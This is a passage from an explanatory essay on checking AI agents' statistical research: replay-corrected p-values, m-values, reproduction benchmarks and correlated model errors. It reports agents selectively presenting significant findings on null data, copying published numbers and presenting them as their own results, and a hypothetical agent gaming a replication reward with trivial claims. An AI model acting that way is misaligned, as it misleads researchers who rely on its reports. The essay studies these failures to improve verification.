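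Reviewing the plan before the experiment would help with poor designs, but AI researchers have hardly used this kind of review. In *The Case Against Registered Reports*, Gundersen (2021) checked the top 20 AI journals. None offered registered reports, though 18 encouraged authors to share code and data. He also searched *Royal Society Open Science*, a general journal that publishes registered reports, and found none on AI.

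The format does not suit all AI research. Gundersen excludes theoretical work and exploratory experiments, which have no hypothesis to test. He also thinks it may be too slow for new ideas, where being first matters more than rigorous evaluation. Most leading AI conferences meet once a year and review papers in a single round, which leaves no time to approve a plan, run the experiment and review the results. He therefore thinks the format is better suited to journals.

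Gundersen rejects the other excuses. An earlier survey he co-wrote found that 81% of papers at top conferences were experimental, so AI is not mainly theoretical. Running experiments on computers does not make the results reliable, since several studies had failed to reproduce published advances or found that they were not real improvements. Despite his paper's title, he concludes that he cannot make a case against registered reports.

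His survey is now old, but registration still seems to be rare in the field. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI venues do not require preregistration. They favour making it mandatory, which would require publishers and reviewers to agree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but the workshops attracted few submissions compared with the main conference.

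## Repeating an AI agent's work to test its claims

If nobody has registered a plan, checking can only begin after the agent has finished. AI agents have an advantage over human researchers here because anyone with the same model, files and prompt can run them again from the start. A language model's parameters do not change during use, so nothing carries over from one session to the next unless the software saves notes. A new run in a clean copy of the folder therefore repeats the same process for choosing an analysis, with fresh randomness.

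The walking team can only guess whether it would still have dropped the latecomers if the scores had been different. If an agent had done the analysis, somebody could change the scores and run it again to see whether it still dropped them.

Rerunning an agent does not add children to the study, so it cannot correct for chance differences in who took part or for a confound in the design. It is also possible only while the developer offers that version of the model.

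### How replaying an agent corrects its p-value

Gunsilius and colleagues use replays to correct the p-value that an agent reports. Suppose there is no effect, and call the reported p-value u. If the agent had fixed its analysis beforehand, a p-value of u or lower would turn up in a share u of all possible datasets. But the agent reports this analysis only on some datasets, and perhaps mostly on those where it looks good. The correct p-value is therefore the share of low p-values among the datasets on which the agent picks this analysis. By Bayes' rule:

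corrected p = u × (rate of picking the analysis when its p-value is u or lower) / (overall rate of picking it)

The fraction on the right is the selection multiplier, λ. If the agent's choice does not depend on how the result looks, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.02, and replays show that it picks the same analysis on 60% of the datasets where that analysis gives p ≤ 0.02, but on only 20% of datasets overall. Dividing 60% by 20% gives a multiplier of 3, so the corrected p-value is 0.06. Out of 10,000 datasets with no effect, the analysis would give p ≤ 0.02 on 200, and the agent would report it on 120 of those. It would report the analysis on 2,000 datasets in all, so 6% of those reports would have p ≤ 0.02.

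Because 10,000 fresh datasets aren't available, the method draws random subsamples from the original data. The agent has to save its chosen analysis as a program. The program runs on every subsample in almost no time and separates the favourable ones (p-value at or below the reported one) from the rest. The researchers then replay the agent once on each of a few hundred subsamples from both groups. After each replay, the agent describes its statistical model and null hypothesis, and only then sees the original description and judges whether the two match.

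The subsamples have to look like real data. Drawing participants with replacement would create duplicates, which an agent might notice and react to. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation did not match the file and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers now change the documentation too.

### What the correction assumes

The correction covers only choices that the agent made. If a researcher reads a dull report, rewrites the prompt and tries again, the replays start from the final prompt and miss the earlier attempts. The method also assumes that the agent's code is right, the description is accurate and the matching is correct. The people, schools or countries in the data must be independent of one another, which rules out time series.

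The agent must also pick the original analysis reasonably often, and it must be about as selective on a subsample as on the full dataset. This last assumption is the most doubtful. An effect that is clear among 2,000 people may not show up among 200, so an agent that pursues it in the full dataset may behave differently on the subsamples, and more replays cannot fix that.

The subsamples still need to be small, because large ones would share whatever features of the original dataset led the agent to choose its analysis. The mathematical guarantee is loose at practical sizes. If each subsample is a tenth of the data and the agent picks the analysis 20% of the time, the proof shows only that these shared features shift the overall reselection rate by at most 28 percentage points. The evidence for the method therefore comes largely from simulations.

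### How well the correction worked

The simulations used GPT-6-Luna, the agent that presented a significant result as its main finding in nearly every dataset that had no effects. The replay test counts a finding as significant only if the upper 95% limit of the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

| Data | Agent's own p-value significant | Significant after replay | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
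| Simulated trials, no effect | 98% | 5.1% | about 5% |
| Real studies, treatment assigned at random afterwards | 97% | 5.9% | about 5% |
| Simulated trials, employment raised by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials, employment raised by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the excess false findings. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials with no effect, it could not assess the finding because none of 640 replays chose the original analysis again. The method treats such findings as non-significant, which accounts for part of its success. This rule guards against false findings, but it would also discard a true one that the agent reached through an unusual analysis.

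The last two rows show that an effect is easier to miss when the outcome is not chosen in advance. A researcher who had named employment as the outcome beforehand would have detected the smaller effect 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the agent with replays. Some of the gap arose because the agent sometimes reported, as its main outcome, one that the programme did not affect.

In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave the agent an exact selection rule so that they could calculate the correct p-value. They told it to report a named regression only if the result favoured the client. The agent chose that regression in 198 of 200 replays where the result was favourable and in 9 of 200 where it was not. These rates gave a multiplier of about 14, which raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.37, close to the exact value of 0.35.

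The corrections were much smaller in the minimum wage study. GPT-6.1-Sol's p-value rose from 0.027 to 0.053, whereas the agent's own correction for 26 tests raised it to 0.70. The replay correction is milder because it adjusts only for how much the agent's choice of this analysis depended on the result, and the agent fairly often chose the analysis even when its result looked poor. Claude Sonnet 5.5's multiplier was 1.00 on the same data, so its p-value stayed at 0.041.

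Computing time is the main expense. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the saved program took to run. The simulations used 240 to 640 replays per finding, the immigration example 1,000, and the minimum wage example 3,000. If each replay cost $1.68, as one run did in the experiments by Miao and colleagues, correcting one p-value would cost about $400 to $5,000. That is a lot for a routine regression but much less than the roughly $25,000 per claim that SCORE spent.

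### The m-value

Miao and colleagues hold the data fixed and vary the analysis. Their m-value ("multiverse value") measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that somebody could reasonably have reported. It is the share of those analyses with a result at least as extreme in the same direction, doubled because a result can be extreme in either direction. If the walking team's gap of 1.5 questions were the largest among its 24 specifications, the m-value would be 2 × 1/24, or about 0.08.

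| | What stays fixed | What varies | What a small value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | The analysis | The data | The result would be unusual if there were no effect |
| Replay-corrected p-value | The agent and its prompt | The data, and with them the chosen analysis | The same, after allowing for how the agent chose |
| m-value | The data | The analysis | Most other reasonable analyses give a less extreme result |

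Listing every reasonable analysis by hand is laborious, so the method, called Agentic Bootstrap, has agents generate them. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues combined every specification tried by their pro- and anti-immigration agents and by 20 agents given no belief. Of the roughly 6,000 results, 4,392 passed an AI review for major errors. The whole set cost about $100, and anyone can compare any number of published claims on the same question against it.

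The middle 95% of these estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the typical confidence interval of a single analysis. Miao and colleagues then placed 897 results from 42 human teams within the set. If the teams had reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the teams and 16.7% for the agents. One team reported an effect about 12 standard errors below zero, with an m-value of 0.03.

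Miao and colleagues read this excess as a sign of substantial selective reporting. That may be right, but about 20% of the human results came from types of statistical model that the agents never used. Those results could fall in the tails because people and agents analyse data differently. The human teams also had less reason than usual to report selectively, since everyone who finished became a co-author.

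The m-value depends on which analyses go into the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views would make a strongly negative estimate look more ordinary, even though the estimate and data stayed the same. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and want every m-value reported with the procedure that produced it. A set of analyses rebuilt with a different agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, ranked the human results in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). But newer models that don't follow an assigned belief may produce a narrower range of analyses, which would change the m-values.

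A claim with a small m-value can still be true, because the best analysis may be one that few people would think of. A fluke in the data will show up in most of the other analyses too, so a false claim can have a large m-value.

The two replay methods can also disagree. The negative estimate in GPT-6-Luna's brief for the pro-immigration group had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 but a selection multiplier of 2.4. The correction raised its p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, but the finding remained significant. The m-value did not reflect the selection because most of the other analyses had also produced negative estimates.

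### AI agents as reproducers of published work

Agents can also rerun other people's analyses. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In each task, the agent receives the original data and code, but not the paper's title or authors, and has to reproduce a specific published result.

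| Agent | Tasks correct | Papers with every task correct | Tasks with no usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 93.4% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 62.1% | 35.8% | 17.8% |

Much of the difference came from repairing old code. The archives often lacked software packages or used file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed these problems every time, while Codex often gave up. Memory of the published papers probably explains little of the agents' success, because Claude Code could fully identify only 11% of the papers from their files, and both agents did about as well on papers published after their training data ended.

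In an earlier benchmark, *REPRO-Bench* (2025), agents judged whether the findings of each of 112 social science papers reproduced. The best accuracy was 36.6%, according to Alizadeh and colleagues. Scores on SocSci-Repro-Bench are not directly comparable, because *REPRO-Bench* requires a judgement about the paper, while nearly all the tasks in the newer benchmark have a result that the researchers had already reproduced by hand three times.

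In SCORE, about 9% of papers with shared data and code failed to reproduce even approximately. Suppose an agent looking for errors checks 100 such papers, flags all 9 bad ones, and fails to reproduce 22% of the good ones, as Claude Code did. It will raise about 20 false alarms, so only about a third of its flags will point to a real error. A person would have to look at each flag, but that is far less work than checking all 100 papers. Newer models probably raise fewer false alarms. No agent can rerun an analysis if the authors never shared the data, as was the case for most of SCORE's papers.

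The benchmark also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report this. Both agents did so every time when they had only the files. Alizadeh and colleagues then added the published paper, and in a further condition also a confirmatory prompt, which asked for the defensible results closest to the published ones:

| Impossible tasks correctly reported | Files only | Files and paper | Files, paper and confirmatory prompt |
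|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents failed, they tended to copy numbers from the paper and present them as their own results. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the confirmatory prompt, but for Claude Code, access to the paper alone accounted for the drop, and the prompt had no further effect. For Codex, the prompt does seem to have lowered performance further. Ten tasks run three times each are too few to establish the exact size of these effects. Even so, an agent that checks a result should not be able to see the published number until it has produced its own.

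The confirmatory prompt also raised Codex's overall score on the 221 tasks from 62.1% to 74.1%, because Codex stopped giving up when code failed to run. Anyone who judged the prompt only by that score would have adopted it.

Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, turn to replication, where agreement with the original data is no longer enough.

### Whether a second model is a second opinion

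Running one agent twenty times shows how much its answers vary, but all twenty runs may make the same mistake, such as misunderstanding how a survey coded missing answers. A different company's model seems a better check, though how much better depends on how different the two models' mistakes are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors had been random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got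 wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. A few questions in any large test have an incorrect answer key, and good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which could partly explain why accurate models look more alike. But when one model judged others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

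When one model checks another's work, the most useful figure is how often the two disagree when at least one is wrong, since only a disagreement alerts anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of these cases in which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 of 100 questions, are both wrong on 10 of them, and give the same wrong answer on 6. At least one is wrong on 30 questions, so the measure is 6/30, or 20%. Comparing their answers would reveal a problem in the other 80% of cases. A second model can therefore be a useful check even if its errors overlap heavily with the first one's, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

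Models' forecasting errors may overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The comparison overstates how much the models share flaws, because some of the overlap comes from the events themselves. For example, two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 10% chance would make identical errors if it happened.

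AI reviews of AI analyses have the same weakness. GPT-6.1-Sol judged 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's minimum wage analyses sound, and the figure rose to 99.5% after Claude Opus 5.5 audited the verdicts. The figure may be this high partly because all three models overlook the same errors.

### Claims that only new evidence can test

In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so neither the author's independence nor new data matters. Most of science has no equivalent check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made hypotheses cheap to produce while testing them remains slow and expensive, and that this gap is widening in most disciplines. At the prices given in earlier sections, the cost of one cancer biology replication, about $30,500, would pay for some 18,000 agent runs at $1.68 each.

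The best-known example involves Co-Scientist, an agent that Google DeepMind developed to propose hypotheses. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before publishing the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations. The one it ranked first matched his team's answer, that the bugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species.

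The central idea, that these genetic elements spread by taking tails from viruses, was already public in a 2023 paper from Penadés's group, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. The unpublished part was that the elements could use tails from different viruses to cross between species. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had the 2023 paper among its inputs. Taking the remaining step was still useful, since the human team had needed years for it, but it was a much shorter step than the usual account suggests.

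The example also provides little evidence about testing. Penadés could recognise the right answer only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. Without them, he would have had five plausible explanations and a reason to start work on the first. Getting the answer early might have saved the laboratory years of looking in the wrong place, but it would still have needed time to confirm the answer.

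In a second example, which included a test, Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In experiments on live human liver cells, neither of his worked, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. With only five drugs, this is weak evidence that the agent chooses better than an expert. If three of the five were assigned to the agent at random, both working drugs would be among them 30% of the time. Success in cells also doesn't show that the drugs would work in patients.

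Google DeepMind recommends more public money for laboratories, including automated ones, and cites a $100 million American programme to build a network of them. Robots can run more experiments at once, but cells still take time to grow. The company sells access to AI, so it has an interest in removing obstacles to AI's use, but the cancer biology project supports its view that laboratory work is slow, since the experiments alone took 90 weeks on average.

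### Using later outcomes to train and grade models

Developers can use even slow results to grade or train a model by recording its predictions now and scoring them when the outcomes arrive. This form of delayed verification has an advantage over asking human or AI reviewers to rate the model's work, because a defensible analysis can persuade a reviewer of a wrong conclusion but cannot change the result of a later experiment.

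The Brier score, which the Center for Open Science used in its forecasting competition, suits this purpose because overconfident forecasts score worse on average. Lower scores are better. If a claim has a 70% chance of replicating, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, while a forecast of 0.95 has an expected score of 0.27. Training a model to reduce its score therefore pushes its forecasts towards the true probabilities.

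SCORE and that competition allow a rough comparison between learning from experts' judgements and learning from real outcomes. SCORE's automated forecasters, which learned from experts' judgements, did not successfully predict which claims would replicate. In the competition, median accuracy rose by 12 percentage points once teams had real outcomes to learn from. The teams also had more time to improve their methods, which may explain part of the gain.

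Replication outcomes are too scarce for much training. Even measuring a forecaster's accuracy to within two percentage points would take about 2,200 outcomes and cost around $55 million at SCORE's prices. SCORE's readers also waited at least eight years for results, while developers now replace their models within months, so the outcomes would mostly help train later models.

Developers can avoid the wait by using questions whose answers are already known, but a model may have read those answers during training. For this reason, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* repeated its analysis without 154 of its 568 questions. Questions about elections or prices resolve within weeks and take almost no effort to score, but skill at answering them may not carry over to cell biology.

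An agent rewarded whenever its claims replicate could do well by reporting obvious facts, such as that older children have bigger feet. Giving more credit for claims that other forecasters doubted would discourage this, but it would also reward unlikely claims that replicate by chance. One replication with a 5% false positive rate is not enough to distinguish these from discoveries, so the most surprising successes would need a second test before anyone trained a model on them.
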